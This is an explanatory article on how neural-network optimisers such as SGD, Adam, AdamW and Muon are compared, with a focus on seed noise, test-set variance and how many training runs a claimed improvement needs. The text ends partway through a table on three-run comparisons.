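# What a few training runs can show when neural-network optimisers are compared

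## How an optimiser comparison is made

An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to change the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine what the network computes. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the program draws a small batch of data, uses a loss function to measure how wrong the network's outputs are on that batch, and computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. A full training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Optimisers differ in what they do to the gradient before changing the weights.

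Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) listed more than a hundred optimisers in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, and noted that for most the only empirical evidence came from the paper that introduced the method. Meanwhile, language-model training has stayed with Adam and its variant AdamW for most of a decade. A paper that proposes a replacement compares networks trained with the established method (the baseline) and with the new one to show which did better.

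### The update rules

Write θ for the weights, g_t for the gradient at step t and α for the learning rate. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts αg_t from the weights. SGD with momentum also keeps a memory m of earlier steps, which fades by a factor β each time:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + \alpha g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - m_t$$

If the gradient stayed constant, m would build up to αg/(1−β). With β = 0.99, that is a hundred times the plain SGD step, so the same learning rate gives very different step sizes with and without momentum.

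Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

The averages m and v both start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing m by 1−β₁ᵗ and v by 1−β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. It then moves each weight by α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. On the first step, m̂ is the gradient g and √v̂ is its absolute value, so every weight moves by almost exactly α, whatever the size of its gradient. Multiplying all gradients by a constant barely changes the steps, because the constant cancels in m̂/√v̂.

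AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \alpha \lambda \theta_{t-1}$$

Earlier practice added the pull to the gradient. Adam then divided it by √v̂ along with everything else, so weights with large gradients shrank less than the others. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) moved the pull outside the division, in a rule that leaves α out of the last term. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) uses the form above, which includes α. At α = 0.001, a weight decay of λ = 0.1 removes a ten-thousandth of each weight per step in the form with α and a tenth in the form without it.

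Muon, by Jordan, Jin and colleagues (*Muon*, 2024), collects momentum for a whole weight matrix. It then uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iterations, to replace the momentum with a matrix that has roughly equal strength in every direction. Muon works only on the weight matrices of hidden layers. According to PyTorch's *Muon* page, users should train the remaining parameters, such as biases and embeddings, with a standard method such as AdamW.

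### One comparison from start to finish

α, β, ε and λ are hyperparameters: somebody has to fix them before training begins. One optimiser with one full set of hyperparameter values, on one dataset and model, makes a configuration. One complete training under a configuration is a run. The seed is the number that starts the random generators, and through them it fixes the initial weights and the order of the data.

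In *DEEPOBS*, a benchmark package for optimisers, Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019) compared SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam on eight problems. One of these problems is enough to show the procedure. In it, a convolutional network trains for 350 passes over CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes.

The next step is to choose the learning-rate grid, the list of rates to try. Schneider and colleagues spread 36 values evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 100, so each was about 1.6 times the one before. They ran each of the three optimisers at every rate, keeping momentum at 0.99 and Adam's other hyperparameters at their published defaults. These runs were tuning trials, meant to find a good rate for each optimiser. The best rates on CIFAR-100 were 0.158 for SGD, 0.004 for SGD with momentum and 0.001 for Adam. The fortyfold gap between the two kinds of SGD is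 explained by the update rule, which multiplies the momentum rate by a factor of a hundred, bringing it to 0.4. Using the same rate for all three methods would have made at least one of them perform much worse.

Once the rates were settled, each winning configuration was run ten times with different seeds to measure how well it performed. The mean accuracies over these repeats were 57.06 per cent for SGD, 60.33 for SGD with momentum and 56.15 for Adam. The results table gives these means, next to learning curves that plot loss and accuracy during training.

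Tuning trials and repeats are both training runs, and papers do not always keep them separate. Schmidt and colleagues did. They gave each tuning trial a single seed, with up to 75 trials per optimiser and problem for each learning-rate schedule, then ran the best setting with ten seeds. They acknowledged that a trial can win because its seed was "lucky" and then do worse over the ten. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) tuned the smaller of its two language models on seed 0 only, with five learning rates each for AdamW and Muon, every rate double the last. Two of the Muon rates finished 0.003 apart in loss, so the choice between them rested on a very small difference. *T-MUON* (2026), which proposes a variant of Muon, ran every rate on its grid with three seeds, chose the rate with the best average, and reported that average. This is more careful than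 tuning on one seed, but the published number comes from the same runs used to choose the rate, and no new run checks it.

The data need a similar separation. The optimiser computes its gradients on the training set. Researchers compare configurations on a separate validation set and keep a test set back until they have made their choices, because a configuration tends to score better on the data used to select it than on new data. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure on 17 tabular datasets in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning*. They use validation data to tune and to decide when to stop training, then retrain the chosen configuration with ten seeds and score it on the test set. DEEPOBS chose its learning rates by test accuracy, so the accuracies above come from the same data used to select the rates. Schmidt and colleagues used the same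 eight problems but tuned on a validation metric. Gorishniy and colleagues point out that optimiser benchmarks for language models usually have no final test stage and report validation performance instead.

### Mean and standard deviation

Let n repeats of one configuration give final scores x₁ to xₙ. Their mean is the sum divided by n. Their standard deviation measures how far single runs scatter around it:

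$$\bar x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

If three hypothetical runs end at losses of 3.280, 3.284 and 3.291, their mean is 3.285. The deviations from the mean are −0.005, −0.001 and 0.006, and their squares add up to 0.000062. Dividing that sum by two, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0056. For a single run, the same formula divides zero by zero, so one run can't show how much results vary between runs, however smooth its learning curve is.

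Papers commonly report results as "mean ± standard deviation". For one of its GPT-2-style language models, *T-MUON* lists a validation perplexity of 47.35 ± 0.081 for AdamW and 42.24 ± 0.118 for Muon, with three seeds each. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the gap of about five points is a difference of 0.11 in loss. This gap is many standard deviations wide. Plenty of published gaps are much smaller, and for those the standard deviation matters as much as the mean. Schneider and colleagues recommended in 2019 that every comparison report both, and attributed the reluctance to do so to the amount of computing required.

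### What "better" can mean

**Lower loss at equal steps.** Both methods train for the same number of steps, or on the same number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the one with the lower final loss wins. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared eleven methods this way, training about 2,900 models in all. The ranking depended on the length of training, so a comparison of this kind shows which method is better only for the number of steps tested. With small batches and a model of 124 million parameters, six methods beat AdamW after one billion tokens, and a version of Muon led. On longer runs, AdEMAMix led and AdamW closed most of the gap.

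One way to compare optimisers is to fix a target loss or error rate in advance and count the steps each one needs to reach it. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) does this for the AlgoPerf benchmark on nine tasks, but counts seconds on fixed hardware instead of steps, since an optimiser that needs fewer steps may take longer over each one. Re-scoring the entries by steps slightly helped methods with slow steps. The choice of target matters more. An entry that just misses the target earns nothing for that task, and making all targets 12 per cent easier moved one implementation of Muon from sixth place to first.

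Many papers express this kind of result as a speedup, and it is possible to compute one from final losses alone. Wen and colleagues fit a curve to AdamW's loss at several amounts of training data D,

$$\hat L(D) = a D^{-b} + c,$$

and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the new method's loss. Dividing that by the data the new method used gives the speedup. If the new method took 10 billion tokens and the curve says 14 billion for AdamW, the speedup is 1.4. The conversion deserves some suspicion, because loss curves flatten: late in training a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a great deal of data. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 for various methods. Wen and colleagues found at most 1.4 against a well-tuned AdamW, and about 1.1 on their largest models.

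A claim of higher test accuracy is about performance on data not used in training, which is what users of a classifier care about. Gorishniy and colleagues found that Muon beat AdamW on 12 of their 17 datasets for a plain network, lost on two, and could not be distinguished from it on three. Tuning also took about three times as long with Muon. A method can therefore be more accurate but slower, or the reverse. In DEEPOBS, Adam had the lowest mean accuracy of the three methods on a dataset of photographed house numbers, 95.25 per cent against 95.37 for plain SGD, but it reached the benchmark's target in less than half the time SGD took.

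### The experiments in the Adam paper

Kingma and Ba made a comparison of this kind when they introduced Adam. They started all optimisers from the same initial weights, searched the hyperparameters "over a dense grid", and showed each method at its best setting.

"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" first compared optimisers on logistic regression, a simple model with a well-behaved loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Adam did about as well as SGD with momentum, and both were faster than the older method AdaGrad. On film reviews, where most inputs are zero, Adam and AdaGrad did about equally well, and both beat SGD by a wide margin. Adam converged better than all the other methods tested when the model was a network with two hidden layers, again trained on MNIST. The last comparison used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Adam and AdaGrad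 both made rapid progress in the first three passes over the data, but after 45 passes AdaGrad was far behind Adam and SGD, so the first three passes alone would have been a very misleading test of AdaGrad.

All these curves show training loss, so they support claims about how low the loss gets and how soon, but not about test accuracy. The omission turned out to matter, as Loshchilov and Hutter wrote three years later that SGD with momentum typically outperformed Adam on image classification. They proposed AdamW to fix this and reported a 15 per cent relative improvement in test error over Adam.

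The text on the experiments does not say how many times each run was repeated, so a reader cannot tell whether a curve shows one run or the average of several. It also does not mention seeds or error bars, or list the grid values for the main comparisons. Giving every method the same initial weights was a sensible precaution, since no method could then benefit from a better start. But if only one set of initial weights was used, the ranking may partly depend on it.

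The lack of a measure of scatter hardly matters for some of the paper's findings. A method called SFO took five to ten times as long per iteration as Adam because it does extra computation, and no choice of seed would change that. It matters more for the convolutional network, where the paper calls Adam's advantage over SGD with momentum a "marginal improvement" and nobody can say whether a second set of runs would have shown it too. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that Adam "consistently outperforms other methods".

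Most papers today report more than this, though three seeds is still common and one is not rare. Readers still have to work out what they can conclude when method B beats method A in the reported runs.

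## Why identical training runs end differently

Two training runs of the same method will end at different losses if their seeds differ, so one will look better than the other. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) gives an example from a language model with 163 million parameters. The baseline reached a test loss of 3.692, and a run with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, ended 0.014 lower. Thomas then reran the baseline twice, changing only the seed. These runs ended 0.018 and 0.038 below the original baseline, both larger drops than the one seen with clipping.

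Seed noise is the standard deviation of the final score across repeated runs of one configuration. A gap between two optimisers is hard to judge without some idea of how large the seed noise is, and that depends on where the noise comes from.

### What a new seed changes

**Initial weights.** Every run starts from weights drawn at random. They can't all start at the same value, because units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and never learn to do different things. Changing the seed changes these values, so training starts at a different point on the loss surface and may settle in a different minimum.

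The training program shuffles the examples before dividing them into batches, so two runs with different shuffles use the same data overall but have different gradients from the first step. When a language model is trained on its data only once, the data order also determines which texts it is trained on while the learning rate is high and which come at the end, when the rate is usually low.

**Dropout and augmentation.** At each step, dropout sets a randomly chosen subset of a layer's values to zero, 10 per cent in Thomas's runs. Augmentation flips, shifts or partly masks the training images at random. Either one changes the gradient even when the weights and the batch are the same.

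Fixing every seed in a program removes all of these differences in principle, but rounding can still make the results differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and when several of them add to the same number in memory, the order of those additions is not guaranteed.

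Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, describe two further causes in the software. Parallel processes that load the data can finish in a different order each time, which reshuffles the batches. Libraries time several algorithms for the same operation when a run starts and keep the fastest, which may differ from one run to the next.

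Pham and colleagues trained one image classifier, a WideResNet, 16 times on CIFAR-100 with the same seeds, GPU and library versions. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 per cent, a gap of 2.9 points. The range of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.5 standard deviations, so this gap corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points. It was the largest such gap in their study, and other set-ups may well vary less. Still, they pointed to a published method whose whole claimed gain on the same network was 0.8 points. They also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 84 per cent did not know, or were not sure, that the software could cause any variation.

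Most of this software noise can be switched off. Pham and colleagues recommend loading data with a single process, restricting the library to deterministic algorithms, and forcing the sensitive additions into a fixed order, though this slows training. Sometimes these steps are unnecessary. Thomas repeated the baseline with the same seed on another rented machine more than a month later, without the strict settings, and got a network identical in every bit. But Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, could never make their image-segmentation task fully repeatable. They also found that changing the GPU model or PyTorch version changed the results. Software noise can therefore be anything from zero to nearly a point of accuracy, and the only way to know how large it is is to run the same seed twice.

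### How a tiny difference grows

A rounding error in the eighth digit seems too small to matter, but training can amplify it. Let δ be the difference between the weights of two runs, and let both take a plain SGD step on the same batch. Their gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the loss surface curves. After the step the difference is

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \alpha H)\,\delta_t .$$

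Along a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − αh. The runs draw together where the surface curves gently upwards, because this factor is smaller than one in size. They move apart where the surface curves downwards, or so steeply upwards that αh is more than 2, because the factor is then larger than one in size. A factor of only 1.01 per step turns a difference of one ten-millionth into 0.002 after a thousand steps. The difference stops growing when the two networks are about as different as networks trained from unrelated seeds.

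Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that a tiny change to a network can alter its final predictions about as much as a new seed does. He trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 passes over the data, the two networks gave different predictions for 5.14 per cent of the test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with different seeds. In short runs the altered weight had less time to take effect, and the predictions differed for 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of images, compared with about 8.5 per cent for different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

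Once training is long enough, varying any one source of randomness produces as much noise as varying all of them, so the noise cannot be divided into a share for each source. If the sources acted independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add up, and fixing one source would remove its share. Jordan gave the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation separate seeds, then varied either one seed or all three, training 4,000 networks in each case. After a single pass over the data, varying all three gave a standard deviation of 1.33 points of accuracy, and varying any one alone gave 25 to 40 per cent less variance. After 64 passes, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for all three.

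In the Adam experiments, Kingma and Ba started every optimiser from the same initial weights. This precaution may help in a short comparison, but two optimisers make different updates from the first step, so their runs separate anyway. In a long comparison, a shared start can't be relied on to give both methods the same luck.

### Which source matters most

Bouthillier and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using two image tasks, two text tasks and one that involved predicting how protein fragments bind. They fixed the hyperparameters, then varied one source of randomness at a time with 200 seeds each. The choice of data, which optimiser comparisons almost never vary, caused the most variance. To vary it, they drew new training sets at random from the pooled examples and tested on examples left out of the draw. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as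 the choice of data, and about as much as the data order.

Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the tuning itself, running 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials for each search method. The searches produced different hyperparameters, which on average caused about as much variance in the final score as different initial weights did. Repeating one tuned configuration does not capture this variance, because every repeat uses the result of the same search. Like Jordan, they warned that the separate contributions to the variance do not add up to the total.

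These measurements are several years old and come mostly from small classifiers. Language models seem to behave similarly, though the evidence is thinner because each run takes more compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model gave a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied. The figure was 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources added, the combined standard deviation would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or 0.0105. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the measured 0.0082 fits Jordan's result but doesn't rule out that the variances add.

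Thomas tried the same separation with three runs of each kind and concluded that most of the noise came from the initial weights, but three runs of each are far too few to show this. The post gives standard deviations of 0.0155 for a completely new seed, 0.0121 for new initial weights only, and 0.0087 for new randomness during training only, which here means mainly dropout. The last two are too large because the calculation didn't divide by the number of runs. The sample standard deviations of the listed losses are 0.019, 0.0085 and 0.0061. Even if the true noise were equal, two sets of three runs would differ by at least as much as the last two figures do about two times in three.

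Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the two main sources of variation between runs separately on a Llama-type model with 124 million parameters. The average gap in loss between two runs was 0.0111 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0162 when only the data order changed. They measured the absolute gap in smoothed training loss at every step after the warm-up, then averaged it over each run and over all pairs of runs, so these figures are not standard deviations of the final loss. For normally distributed results, the average gap between two runs is about 1.13 standard deviations, so the standard deviations would be near 0.010 and 0.014.

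Training loss is measured on the current batch. Two runs with the same data order train on the same batch at each step, while runs with different orders train on different batches, some of which are harder. Part of the 0.0162 therefore comes from the batches and not from any difference between the networks, even after smoothing, so it doesn't prove that the data order matters more. The general size of the differences is more useful. Liu and colleagues note that recent studies of language-model optimisers routinely treat loss differences of around 0.01 as meaningful, and in their own set-up two seeds of the same optimiser differ by roughly that much during training.

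### The finite test set

A network's accuracy on 10,000 test images estimates its accuracy on the whole population of images the test set came from. Jordan asked how much of the variation in accuracy between runs would remain if it were measured on that whole population, and how much comes from the limited number of test images.

Keller Jordan trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. With 64 passes over the data, accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. They did after short training, but after 64 passes the correlation had almost vanished. The best quarter of runs on the first half were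 only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Individual images show why. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get image i wrong. Nearly all networks get the easy images right, but some images are close calls, which one run gets right and the next gets wrong. Jordan found that the errors on different images were almost independent. One image, for example, was correct in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. Independence predicts that both would be correct in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83. When errors are independent, the number of mistakes behaves like the result of many separate coin flips, each with its own odds. The variance on a test set of n images is then

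$$\sigma^2_{\text{test}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{population}} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

The coin flips alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the 0.149 observed. Subtracting the variances leaves a population standard deviation of only about 0.033 points, so about 95 per cent of the variance between runs came from chance results on borderline images in this particular set.

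A gap between two single runs on the test set can therefore almost disappear on new images. If two runs of the same configuration differ in accuracy by 0.3 points, the better network got 30 more of these 10,000 images right, and scoring it again would give the same result. But its expected advantage on new images is 0.3 × 0.033²/0.149², or about 0.015 points. In a case like this, rerunning a configuration until the test accuracy looks good barely improves accuracy on new images.

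For problems with two classes, Jordan derived a rule for estimating the variance between runs without repeated training. If the average error rate is e, the variance on a test set of n examples is about e/(2n), provided the population variance is small. An error rate of 10 per cent on 1,000 examples gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The derivation assumes that the networks are well calibrated as a group, meaning, for example, that if 30 per cent of runs assign certain images to a class, 30 per cent of those images belong to it. The rule's predictions closely matched the measured noise on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

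Averaging over many seeds removes the random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which are the same in every run. One method may suit these 10,000 images better than it would another 10,000. For a single network with accuracy p on n images, the usual formula for this uncertainty is √(p(1−p)/n), which gives 0.23 percentage points at 94.4 per cent. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with the variation they saw when they resampled the data. Two methods scored on the same images share much of this error, so less of it affects the difference between them, but adding seeds does not remove the rest.

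Jordan himself found two limits to his result. The first was in fine-tuning the language model BERT-large on a small dataset. Over 1,000 runs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points. He estimated that accuracy on the whole population from which the test examples were drawn would have a standard deviation of 2.08 points, so some runs really were much better than others. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The second limit concerns test data that differ from the training data. A thousand ImageNet classifiers were nearly equal on ordinary photographs, with a population standard deviation of 0.034 points, but on sketches of the same objects it was 0.257 points.

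The loss of a language model is a third case. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in validation loss. The estimated error from the finite validation set was 0.00063, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance. On CIFAR-10 the finite test set accounted for about 95 per cent. The difference is probably because the validation set held 204,800 sequences and loss changes smoothly, whereas each image is either right or wrong. If all five runs used the same sequences, even 5 per cent is an overestimate, because the runs would share much of the sampling error. A loss gap between two language models is therefore more likely to hold on new data than a small accuracy gap between two image classifiers, but it may still be due to the seed.

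Papers often give language models' benchmark scores an error bar based only on the number of questions, which leaves out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured that variation for fine-tuning by changing only the seed and keeping the data, settings and benchmark fixed. The variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

### Why a noise figure does not transfer

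Repeating training runs takes a lot of compute, but using a noise estimate from someone else's paper instead rarely works.

Published figures for the variation between identical runs are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives losses for AdamW and Muon with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003 over six seeds. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.4 times larger, between 0.005 and 0.007. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's last few checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) before comparing seeds, which smooths out some of the variation. It also proposes measuring the scatter among the last checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. This is useful when a second run isn't feasible,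 but it measures how much one run fluctuates near its end, and two steady runs can still finish far apart.

Even within one set of runs, noise depends on the metric. The 16 WideResNets of Pham and colleagues differed by up to 2.9 points in overall accuracy, but their accuracy on the class "camel" ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 per cent. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared two ways of training a 3-billion-parameter language model, with three seeds each. In every category of benchmark task, the gain had the same sign in all three seeds. A measure of how well the model retrieves text word for word improved in two seeds and got worse in the third, so three seeds were not enough to settle the direction of that effect.

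The variation between runs also depends on the learning rate, batch size and data augmentation. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, seed noise was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or with smaller batches than at the best setting. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of 13 learning rates and found that the rate with the highest average accuracy, 0.5, also had the least noise. Doubling it raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated population variance rose fivefold. He suggested that the best rate is generally the highest one that does not cause real differences between runs. If so, a noise figure measured at a well-tuned rate will be too small for a badly tuned one. Removing augmentation left 3.5 times as much variance as removing 80 per cent of the training images, although average accuracy fell to the same 87.5 per cent in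 both cases.

The amount of noise can also depend on the optimiser. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), the spread across seeds was ±0.010 for AdamW and only ±0.001 to 0.002 for Muon, so a noise estimate taken from the Muon runs would be far too small for AdamW. Muon is not always less noisy, though. In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, the two optimisers had almost the same noise on language models, and Muon's test loss was slightly noisier on one of two image tasks. Gradient clipping can also affect the noise. In *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), an image classifier trained with AdamW reached an average loss of 0.334 both with and without clipping, but the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.004 with it and 0.012 without.

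The same work also compared five methods on a language model with 51.5 million parameters, using two sets of initial weights and one fixed data order. At the best learning rate, the methods' average losses were within 0.032 of each other. AdamW's loss alone differed by 0.026 between the two sets of initial weights, so a ranking of the five methods would mean very little.

Two runs that differ by 0.026 have a standard deviation of 0.018, nearly seven times the OpenEuroLLM figure for a model of almost the same size. The table compares these values with others for language models, including two results from *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026). Some of the standard deviations are calculated from the published losses or standard errors.

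| Parameters | What varied | Runs | Seed noise in loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | initial weights | 5 | 0.0033 | Abu Ayyash |
| 50 million | weights and data order | 5 | 0.0027 | *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* |
| 51.5 million | initial weights | 2 | 0.018 | *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* |
| 123 million | seed | 3 | 0.006 | Abu Ayyash |
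| 163 million | weights and dropout | 3 | 0.019 | Thomas |
| 287 million (AdamW) | seed | 6 | 0.005 | *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* |
| 300 million | weights and data order | 5 | 0.008 | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| 539 million (AdamW) | seed | 6 | 0.007 | *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* |

There is no clear trend with size. The models also differ in data, training length, learning rate and batch size, and the figures from two or three runs are very rough. The table gives an order of magnitude at best. For small language models the noise is somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02, and many claimed improvements fall in that range.

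### The headline seed that came last

Abu Ayyash's two rows come from testing a change to the network's architecture rather than an optimiser, but the comparisons have the same form. The proposed model splits its internal vectors into three equal parts, or phases. In the main experiments with 5.5 million parameters, all run with seed 42, it reached a perplexity of 13.90. Abu Ayyash then trained it from four more sets of initial weights, keeping the data order fixed. Those runs ended at 13.79, 13.83, 13.84 and 13.89, so the main result was the worst of the five. The five runs averaged 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046.

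The published figure came from an unlucky run and slightly understated the proposed method's performance. Nobody could have known that from the single run, which might just as easily have been the best of the five. Later tests also used this run as their reference point. A four-phase version scored 13.87 with seed 42 and so seemed to beat the three-phase version by 0.03, but that difference is smaller than the noise.

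At 123 million parameters a single seed was more misleading. With seed 42, three phases beat one phase by 0.10 in perplexity and led at all 30 checkpoints. Those checkpoints all came from the same pair of runs, so they were not independent evidence. Abu Ayyash added two more seeds, and the one-phase model won with both, by 0.13 and 0.21. Seed 42 had produced the three-phase model's best run of the three and the one-phase model's worst. Across all three seeds, the one-phase model was ahead by an average of 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09, and Abu Ayyash withdrew the claim that three phases were best at this size.

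## What one, three and ten runs can establish

In Abu Ayyash's three-seed comparison, the gap between the two models was smaller than its standard error, which is the typical amount the gap would change by chance if someone repeated the whole experiment. A gap that small is weak evidence that either method is better.

The standard error depends on the seed noise σ and the number of runs n. The mean of n independent runs has a variance of σ²/n, and subtracting one mean from another adds their variances. If both methods are equally noisy, the standard error of the difference is

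$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} .$$

This comes to 1.41σ with one run per method, 0.82σ with three and 0.45σ with ten. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

### One run per method

A new optimiser that is only as good as the old one will still, by chance, finish with the lower loss in half of its single-run comparisons. One that is better by one σ wins 76 per cent of them, and one that is better by two σ wins 92 per cent. The better optimiser therefore often wins, but one run of each gives no estimate of σ, so a reader can't tell whether the gap in loss is large compared with the variation between runs.

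With only one run per optimiser, σ, the standard deviation between seeds, can be estimated from other runs. If σ is known, the 95 per cent interval for the true difference is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 2.8σ for single runs. *LoopTitan* (2026), which compares language models that use some of their layers more than once, takes roughly this approach to single runs. Extra seeds for a few of its models gave a standard deviation of 1.31 thousandths of a bit per byte (a unit of loss) under AdamW and 0.62 under Muon. The paper counts a difference only if it exceeds two standard errors. That threshold is 3.7 thousandths under AdamW and 1.7 under Muon for single runs, and 2.1 and 1.0 for three seeds each.

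Estimating noise separately for each optimiser changed one conclusion. Two of the AdamW models, each trained with three seeds, differed by 1.9. That difference is within AdamW's own noise threshold of 2.1, but it would have counted as real under the threshold of 1.7 obtained by pooling both optimisers.

Some gaps are so large that a rough estimate of the noise is enough to judge them. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) proposed SF-NorMuon, a schedule-free version of NorMuon. NorMuon is a version of Muon that also evens out the size of the updates across the rows of a weight matrix. In the schedule-free version, a running average of the weights replaces the usual decaying learning rate, so training can stop at any point. In a model with 125 million parameters, removing momentum from SF-NorMuon raised the final loss from 3.14 to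 3.28. The noise, estimated from three seeds of a shorter run, was about 0.002. Even if the true noise were ten times that, the gap of 0.14 would still be about five standard errors of the difference.

In the same set of experiments, the loss rose from 3.136 to 3.142 when the row-by-row normalisation was removed. Apte and colleagues describe this difference as reaching the same loss about 12 per cent faster with the normalisation. With one run on each side, a gap of 0.006 is about two standard errors if the noise is 0.002, and less than one if it is 0.005. The noise estimate also came from runs an eighth as long. The single runs show that momentum matters, but not whether the normalisation helps.

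One run is also enough for claims about what is possible. A run that trains stably to the end shows that the method can work at that size, and a single divergence refutes a claim that it never diverges. Measuring speed takes few training runs too. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on language models, Verma (2026) accepts a single seed for throughput if repeated batches are timed, but not for an accuracy gain of two points.

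For large models, often only one run per configuration is feasible. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so most of the paper's results come from one run per configuration. The extra seeds went to the configuration that the conclusions relied on most.

### From three runs to ten

With several runs per method, each group of runs provides its own noise estimate, s. Two optimisers may not be equally noisy, so Welch's interval keeps the two estimates separate:

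$$(\bar x_A-\bar x_B)\ \pm\ t_\nu\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}, \qquad \nu=\frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\frac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\frac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

The degrees of freedom, ν, measure how much information the runs provide for estimating the noise. The multiplier t_ν is chosen so that, over many experiments, about 95 per cent of such intervals contain the true difference. It would be 1.96 if the noise were known exactly. With three runs per method and equal noise in both methods, ν is 4 and the multiplier is 2.78. At ν = 2 it is 4.30. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that two equally good methods would produce a gap that large, relative to its standard error, in fewer than one experiment in twenty.

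The table shows what this means for three, five and ten runs of each method, assuming normally distributed results and equal noise.

| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest measured gap that is significant | Minimum detectable difference | 95% interval for the true noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82σ | 2.3s | 3.1σ | 0.5s to 6.3s |
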